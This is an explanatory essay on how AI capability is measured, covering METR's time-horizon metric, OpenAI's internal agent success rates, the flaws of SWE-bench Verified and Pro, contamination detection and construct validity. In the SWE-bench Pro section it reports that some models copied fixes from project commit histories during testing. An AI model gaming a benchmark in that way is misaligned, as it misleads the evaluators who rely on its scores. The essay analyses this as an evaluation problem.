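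The factor of two is a theorem about an imaginary AI and isn't based on measurements. It depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. Real users ask most often about common subjects, which training data also cover most densely, and that would shrink the penalty and could reverse it. Gans thinks that many benchmarks come close to weighting gaps equally or favour well-covered areas. That's plausible for school-style exams but less so for benchmarks made of deliberately obscure questions. Because error here is the squared distance from the right answer, "twice as optimistic" doesn't mean that a model with 90% on a benchmark will get 80% in use. The assumption that tasks lie on a single line matters less, since tasks spread over several dimensions would also fall disproportionately in the large gaps, though the exact factor would change.

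### Errors over many steps

A model's ability can also vary with the length of the task. The calculation for the Tower of Hanoi applies to any task of n steps. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task correctly with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 0.37.

Under these assumptions, an improvement that would barely show on a benchmark of single steps can double the length of job that a model has an even chance of finishing. At 99% success per step, that length is about 69 steps. At 99.5%, it is about 138.

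The calculation no longer holds if the model can find and repair its mistakes. Suppose it fixes nine in ten before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Programming suits this kind of repair because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. An agent can't retry in this way after it has sent a customer the wrong price.

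Mistakes may also come in clusters. If 1% of a model's steps are wrong, but all of them are in one job in a hundred where it misread the instructions, it still completes the other 99. A model can also do worse on long tasks than expected if one early mistake makes later ones more likely. Predicting how a model will do on long tasks from its accuracy on short ones therefore requires knowing how it makes mistakes and how hard they are to fix, so it is safer to test long tasks directly.

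### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known attempt comes from the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for the version with 228 software tasks. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR had several engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then ran each AI several times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

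log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The constant α is higher for a more capable AI, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The curve crosses 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

For example, a hypothetical AI with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes, has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On the same curve, its chance of success is 77% at 16 minutes and 23% at 256 minutes, and it reaches 80% only for tasks of 13 minutes or less. Saying that it "can do hour-long tasks" therefore overstates its reliability, because it would fail about half of them.

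The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, regardless of how long the AI takes. It is also another average, so a 50% chance of success at one hour might mean that the AI succeeds half the time at every hour-long task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and never at the rest. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, lie between these extremes. Of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, the model solved four reliably, ten some of the time and five never.

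The horizon is an average, so it depends on which tasks METR includes. When it enlarged its task set in January, METR (2026) wrote that the work had shown how important it was to define the distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A horizon measured on automatically scored software tasks is weak evidence of, for example, how long a legal task the same model could complete.

### Whether the human times are right

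Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times are too unreliable to support any conclusion. The original set had roughly three successful timings per task. METR recruited the engineers it timed largely through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin thinks most had more to gain by going slowly. When METR compared these recruits with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, its own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. An hour-long task on METR's chart might take such an insider three to twelve minutes.

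METR answers that the trend matters more than the level, and would hold even if the absolute figures were off by a factor of ten. Multiplying every human time by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the error may not be the same for every task, because people who don't know the code could lose far more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, the real doubling time would be longer.

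*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the level. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's engineers were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so at least one flaw in the human data makes the AI look less capable. The doubling time could still change if stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, but this remains untested because METR hasn't published the necessary data.

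The level of the time horizon matters to a firm deciding what to delegate, and its slope matters to anyone forecasting. But the slope is also hard to interpret, because human time is only a rough measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that people spend much of their time on short tasks getting started and submitting. METR watched recordings of its engineers and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons themselves have grown exponentially.

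### Messy tasks

In its 2025 preprint, METR listed several systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every METR task, the AI deals with no other agents, resources are rarely limited, the environment changes only when the AI acts on it, and very few tasks penalize a single mistake. The last difference matters for compounding errors because an AI that can recover from its mistakes will have a longer horizon on METR's tasks than in work that doesn't allow recovery.

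To measure the difference, METR rated tasks of a minute or more on 16 "messiness" factors. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because the messier half is closer to what software engineers do. METR instead emphasized that the models, though worse at messy tasks, improved at a similar rate on both halves. These readings are compatible, since in 2025 a firm had good reason to care about the 30% and a forecaster about the improvement. However, the 30% describes models available by March 2025, not current ones.

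METR's evidence about the trend is also weaker than it looks, because its tasks have an average messiness score of 3.2, so dividing them in half mostly separates very clean tasks from fairly clean ones. Similar progress on both halves is weak evidence about progress on tasks that would score 12.

### Running out of difficult tasks

By early 2026, METR also had a more practical problem, since models were solving nearly all of its tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

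The interval is wide because METR needs failures as well as successes to find where the curve crosses 50%. There were few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so the upper end was almost unconstrained. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. The estimate on METR's site is lower, at 12 hours, probably because METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. METR (2026) reported in March that the correction had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

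METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, called even the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". By August, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and it would require finding someone who could spare a month.

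*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports new results on tasks relevant to AI research. The update includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was around seven months.

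Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a person would need to design a useful evaluation would not have predicted whether a model could do it.

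### Success rates inside OpenAI

METR chooses its own tasks, so its results can't show what happens when a company's researchers hand over whatever they are working on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, uses data from such work to estimate how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company without human help.

The agents' success varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A team that delegated equal numbers of the two tasks would see 52% overall, and could move that figure by 20 points or more just by changing the mix. News coverage can also easily turn a figure for one kind of task into a claim about a whole field.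 The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, goes on to say that agents "stumble on core software engineering", though the 25% is for one specialised kind of code.

Success also fell with length and rose over time:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid improvement. Some of it could come from researchers learning over those seven months which jobs to give the agents, but they could equally have become more ambitious and given them harder jobs.

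The table also allows a rough check on compounding. If a task in the longer band were two tasks from the shorter band in a row, and the agent had to get both right, October's 46% success rate on the shorter band would imply 0.46², or 21%, on the longer one. The actual figure was 35%. The agents may be correcting their mistakes as they work, or OpenAI's work may include some jobs that agents nearly always finish and others that they nearly always fail, with length making little difference.

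The October figures are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a 40-hour work week. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses through the midpoints of the two bands, the agents reach 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% on tasks of about a quarter of an hour. Forty hours is about 18 times the 50% figure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those on METR's scale are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

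Naam is right that nobody should read METR's horizon as the length of job an AI can take over at a company. But the ratios are a poor measure of the error. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from another index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than taking them from METR's tests. The estimates of human hours may also assume different workers. If OpenAI's are for its own researchers, who know the code, and METR's are for outsiders seeing it for the first time, that difference could account for much of the gap at 50%, since METR found that insiders were 5 to 18 times faster.

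Using an 80% threshold makes the gap look larger still. Some real tasks are impossible as assigned, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%.

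## Leaked answers and faulty grading in coding tests

Impossible tasks appear in benchmarks as well as in companies' work. SWE-bench was the standard test of AI programming for about two years, but its grader could reject correct answers on many tasks. The grader also passed incomplete work, and some models had seen the solutions in training. OpenAI, METR and several university groups have since examined the benchmark in detail, so we know unusually well how its scores went wrong.

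### How a task is made

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds its tasks from the public records of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature files a report, called an issue. A programmer then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, usually with tests to show that it works. If the project's maintainers are satisfied with the change, they merge it into the project's code.

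SWE-bench draws its 2,294 coding tasks from about 90,000 pull requests. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. The model gets the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines of code, and has to write a patch (a set of edits). It doesn't see the tests or the human programmer's patch, which averages 33 lines. The model's patch must pass the tests that the old code failed, as well as older tests that check whether everything else still works. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

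The design takes little extra work because it reuses tests the projects already had. But the programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix they could see, not to accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one.

### What a faulty grader does to a score

Let c be the share of a model's patches that are right, s the share of right patches that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong patches that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

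P = cs + (1 − c)f

Suppose a model writes 60 right patches and 40 wrong ones, and the grader accepts 85% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 51 right patches and 8 wrong ones pass, for a score of 59%. The grader misjudged 17 of the 100 patches, but it would look excellent to someone who only compared the score with the true rate of 60%, because the 9 right patches it rejected nearly offset the 8 wrong ones it accepted.

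The two errors cancel only for models of about that strength. With the same grader, a weak model that gets 20% right scores 33%, which is 13 points too high, and a strong one that gets 90% right scores 78.5%, which is 11.5 points too low. The grader multiplies the true difference between any two models by s − f, here 0.65, so the 70-point gap between these two shrinks to 45.5. A perfect model would score 85%. As models improve, wrongly rejected patches affect the score more than wrongly accepted ones, because the models produce fewer wrong patches.

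If s is the share of correct patches that pass the tests and f is the share of incorrect patches that pass, then a model with pass rate P wrote correct patches for a share c = (P − f)/(s − f) of the tasks. But measuring s and f requires people to judge a sizeable sample of patches, and both can differ between models. For example, a model that saw the reference fix in training may know details that the tests require but the issue doesn't mention. Its s is then higher than other models', so it can outscore a model that is better at programming.

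### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three engineers to a task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Companies began quoting their scores on this version when they released models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

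OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) examines the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so they crash at the start if a working fix calls its function something else. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy closed three issues, and the task based on it describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

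In all, 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were faulty. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible through programming alone was 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the record.

Some models' training data contained test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework involved, had added such a parameter in about version 4.1.

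OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, trying different approaches over up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the reference fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash once reproduced both when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so the audit doesn't show how much memorization raised any model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

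### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the recommendation was withdrawn after five months, in July 2026, when OpenAI published a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

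These figures imply that models were passing broken tasks. A model that solved every sound task would score about 70%, so to reach 80.3% it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other broken tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

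A model could also have looked up the answer during the test. A project's commit history records every change to its code, and if the history runs past the date of the issue, it contains the fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch deletes the later history and cuts off the network when it runs that older benchmark. Even with these precautions, Epoch labels the benchmark "Flawed".

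Broken tasks alone can't explain a rise of 57 points, since the same tasks were broken eight months earlier. The models must have become better at programming, or at this test, or both. Outsiders can't work out how much each contributed by rescoring models on the sound tasks, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to find coding tasks whose tests reject reasonable correct fixes. They gave both models each task's description and tests and asked whether every such fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that already had reliable labels, this method caught 89% of the strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. On the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro.

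Aggarwal and Hu also loosened the tests for the flagged Verified tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Looser tests also let through more bad patches. When the researchers loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. So 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches from the flagged tasks that were correct.

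### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR published a study of the opposite error. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches as though deciding whether to merge them, without knowing which patches came from AI. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the AI patches.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written reference fixes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% was credited with 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.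 Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

On the same data, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success) was about 50 minutes using the automatic grader's results and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short and the fitted curve has to extend beyond them.

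METR's evidence about the trend is much weaker. The maintainers' figure rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant by the usual threshold. When the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and could easily be zero.

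METR doesn't claim to have found the limit of the models' abilities. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor reads the maintainers' comments and revises. Better prompting might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the 24 points apply to models that companies have since replaced.

How much of the gap comes from grading error depends on the claim. A clumsy patch that fixes the bug should pass if a company claims that its model can fix bugs, but not if it claims that the model can contribute to a software project. The stricter standard lowers c and raises f in the formula, even though the grader hasn't changed.

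### Why METR and OpenAI seem to disagree

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected good work and found few cases. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches on 27 issues and would have merged a failed patch for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI had found that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were faulty.

With only 27 issues, METR's true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. But the larger reason for the gap is that OpenAI chose tasks a strong model kept failing, while METR's failed patches came from a pilot and a later check, with no such filter. Suppose that on 20 of 100 tasks the tests reject every correct fix, and on the other 80 they make no mistakes. A weak model that gets half of all tasks right passes 40 and fails 60, and 10 of its failures (17%) are correct fixes. A strong model that gets 95% right passes 76 and fails 24, and 19 of its failures (79%) are correct fixes. The same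 benchmark therefore looks far worse in a sample of the strong model's failures.

Aggarwal and Hu found this pattern in real data. Among SWE-bench Verified tasks, their two judges flagged 5% of those that nearly all of the 30 best submissions solved and 85% of those that none solved.

METR and OpenAI also asked different questions. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct fix. METR's maintainers asked whether a particular rejected patch deserved merging, and it might not, even if the test it failed was unfair.

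On SWE-bench Verified, the two kinds of grading error seem to partly cancel, since overly strict tests reject correct patches and weak tests accept wrong ones. If every patch that passed the loosened tests was correct, the strict tests wrongly failed each of the 30 best submissions on between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45, or nine points. To find wrong patches that weak tests accept, *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generates plausible but wrong patches and then writes tests to catch them. According to Aggarwal and Hu, those extra tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30. Since the top submissions pass about 75% of tasks, this would lower their scores by about 15 points.

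On these numbers, the scores were about six points too high overall, but that estimate is unreliable because the nine points are an upper limit and the 15 may include good patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies, that additional tests can reject valid alternative patches while exposing missed faults. They chose not to pool error rates from different sets of patches.

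### How researchers detect contamination

The most direct way to check for leaked answers is to search the training data for the test items, but few companies share that data. Even when the data is available, a search for matching text misses items that have been reworded.

Researchers can instead prompt the model for the fix, as OpenAI did. A model that recites a reference fix has certainly seen it, but it might have been able to write the fix anyway, so this doesn't prove that the score is too high. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) gives a model the same problem in separate sessions, on the theory that a remembered answer will stay the same and a reasoned one will vary. This seems less reliable for a one-line bug with one obvious fix. The paper also cites an earlier finding of a simpler leak, in which the issue or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of successful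 patches.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model had the opportunity to learn the fix during training. It takes snippets of code that recur within one project but are rare elsewhere, gives the model the beginning of each, and measures how often the model completes it exactly. Frequent success suggests that the project was in the training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Removing the tasks that met both conditions lowered the top ten submissions' success rate on one-to-four-hour tasks by more than a relative 20%. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so memorization seems to have mattered less as models improved.

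A fourth approach is to disguise the project. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models working copies in which they had renamed the files and functions, reordered the definitions and rewritten the code around the bug. The bug itself stayed the same. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, with GPT-5.4-mini dropping from 46.8% to 35.6%. The new names caused most of the drop, and rewording the issue made almost no difference.

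The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise did not add difficulty, but it is not conclusive. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could mask.

Familiarity with a project is also different from knowing the answers. Someone who has worked with Django for years finds the right file quickly, and we'd call that experience. A model's familiarity with Django helps a firm that uses it, but not a firm whose code has never been public. The score on the disguised projects is the better guide for that second firm.

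Companies now run such checks on their own models. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A score can also rise without any leak if a model trains on similar tasks. Jimenez and colleagues released 19,000 training tasks with SWE-bench, taken from 37 other projects to avoid overlap with the test. Making more has since become very cheap. *SWE-Factory* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that turns GitHub issues into tasks for training or testing. Using a small model, it produced 269 valid tasks from 671 issues, at an average of 4.5 cents each.

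A model that trains on thousands of tasks like those in SWE-bench may score higher on the benchmark because it has become a better programmer. It may also score higher because it has learned habits that help only on this sort of test, such as expecting a short fix or copying the conventions that hidden tests tend to enforce.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports an experiment on MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems set in short stories. The researchers split the problems into halves and wrote four new versions of each problem in one half, keeping its logical structure but changing the surface details. They mixed these 500 items into 10,000 training examples, a rate per problem that they estimated from real training data. On the half they had not used, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than counterparts trained without the 500 items.

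If the models had learned to reason better in general, they should also have improved on a related benchmark of detective stories. Mostly they didn't, though one improved modestly and another scored so close to chance that its lack of improvement is weak evidence. Programming was a clear exception. Training on rewritten problems from MBPP, a set of short coding exercises, raised a model's score on another set, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%. So practice on one coding test can carry over to a similar one, but nobody has shown in this way how far practice on SWE-bench carries over to other work.

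Standard filters would not have prevented any of this, because they look for shared strings of text. The best filter removed only 6.5% of the rewritten duplicates that the researchers found in a real training set.

This mechanism belongs to both the generalisation account and the measurement account, because the model may have learned something as narrow as the order-number rule for emails, and its test score also means something different. In 2023, a model would have needed broad programming skill to do well on SWE-bench, because hardly any model had practised on such tasks. After heavy practice, the same score is weaker evidence of that skill, even if every test is fair and every answer has stayed secret. A new benchmark of a different kind would fix the measurement, but it wouldn't broaden what the model had learned.

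Some developers would say that narrow learning is not a defect if training covers everything people want done. *Soft Contamination* takes this objection seriously, and it is a good one for a firm whose work is short Python bug fixes. But a buyer would need to know what the training covered, and companies rarely disclose that.

### Tasks written for the purpose

Both of OpenAI's audits recommend original tasks written by people who know the subject. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes this approach. Engineers wrote 100 tasks for projects they knew, along with marking schemes that give partial credit, and the organisers keep 76 of the tasks private. Some evidence suggests that writing tasks from scratch produces fairer tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applied one quality check to several benchmarks and kept 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but 110 of the 113 in DeepSWE, a benchmark of original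 tasks.

Private tasks are hard to leak, but the public ones still show developers what kinds of task to train on. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also selected tasks that are difficult for current frontier models. That keeps scores low enough to be informative, but selecting tasks that strong models fail also risks selecting ones with faulty grading, a problem seen in OpenAI's 138 tasks.

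## From a test score to a general ability

Suppose engineers wrote new coding tasks, kept them secret, and built a grader that never made a mistake. A score of 90% would then fairly measure how well a model does tasks of that kind. It still wouldn't show that the model can program, let alone reason, because those abilities are constructs, which testers can only infer from performance. On the measurement account, a capability claim can therefore fail even when the tasks and grading are sound.

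### What Olympiad problems show

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, discuss a model that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might infer that the model can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, which testers can measure directly, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. To judge such claims, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity from psychology:

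| Validity | What it asks | In the Olympiad example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover everything relevant? | Do contest problems include the mathematics, or the kinds of reasoning, that the claim is about? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict an accepted standard? | Do models that do better on Olympiad problems also do better on the textbook? |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended ability and nothing else? | Do the problems require reasoning, or is remembering similar ones enough? |
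| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Would the model do as well with questions in another format? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Would developers chasing medals neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

The textbook claim depends mainly on criterion validity. Salaudeen and colleagues find the claim reasonable on the grounds that Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. Their reason is doubtful, since pupils can solve the problems without linear algebra, but the claim could still be true. If Olympiad scores predicted textbook scores across many models, a buyer who wanted textbook answers could rely on the Olympiad scores without knowing what ability produced them.

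The claim about reasoning needs more evidence. Olympiad scores should correlate with other tests of mathematical reasoning (convergent validity) and much less with tests of other abilities, such as memorization or verbal fluency (discriminant validity). If reasoning has several parts, the test results should also group to match those parts (structural validity). Human reasoning includes common sense, adapting to new situations and monitoring one's own thinking, and a mathematics contest reveals little about any of them.

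A test may support a narrow claim even if it is too weak to support a broad one. GPQA, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and at least one developer has presented it as a measure of graduate-level reasoning. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is good evidence that GPQA tests specialized knowledge. So a high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those sciences. A claim that the model can answer such questions in other formats would require comparing the results with other tests, and a claim about general reasoning would require much more evidence.

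The European Union's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. If those benchmarks measure the wrong thing, the Act can impose extra legal duties on the wrong models.

### Three theories of construct validity

Psychologists have argued about construct validity for about seventy years, and their three main theories set different standards for a claim such as "this model can reason".

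Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct by its place in a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise in perfect step, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

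Such evidence can persuade researchers to adopt a construct but never proves it correct. When two tests that should agree don't, either test or the theory may be at fault. People also have to share the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them.

Cronbach and Meehl also make a point about coaching that applies directly to models trained on benchmark-like tasks. A test is still a good measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, but a poor one if only the scores improve.

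The second theory treats validity as a property of the argument that people build on a score. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that researchers should write out every inference from the answers to the interpretation and use of the score, state the assumptions behind each one, and judge whether they are plausible. For the invented coding test, they would examine each step from 90 passes to a conclusion about a programmer's job. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended validity to the social consequences of using a score. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the meaning of a score and the case for using it are incompatible concerns that need different methods. For example, a test could measure reasoning well and still be a bad way to decide which models to regulate.

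*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a simpler and stricter theory. A test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Correlations alone do not meet this standard, because they can have another cause. If larger models do better at everything, their scores for reasoning and memory will rise together whether or not anything inside them can properly be called reasoning.

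### Borrowing a theory of human abilities

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. Borsboom's standard would require researchers to show that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its behaviour. So far they have mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition and the Golden Gate Bridge. Messick's and Kane's theories don't require this, but they give little help in defining reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl's network at least specifies which other abilities should accompany reasoning and which should not. Such networks should also be easier to test on models than on people, because it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model but hard to give the same people tests of many different abilities.

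Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw the network before they write any test. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, combine the scores with weights, and check the correlations across many models. Freiesleben bases a first network on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results. The theory places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

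This theory is about people and may not apply to language models. Some studies suggest that the models combine high reasoning scores with very low working memory, which is not what the theory predicts. Freiesleben accepts that a network for machines may turn out differently, but thinks the human one is the right place to start because readers will understand "reasoning" as they would for a person. That is a good reason to check whether the human pattern holds for models, because if it doesn't, people who hear that a model reasons well will wrongly assume that it has the abilities that usually accompany good reasoning.

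Freiesleben's advice for conflicts between theory and data is less convincing. Freiesleben says researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That's sensible in any one case, but if researchers always doubted the benchmark first, no result could count against applying the human theory to machines.

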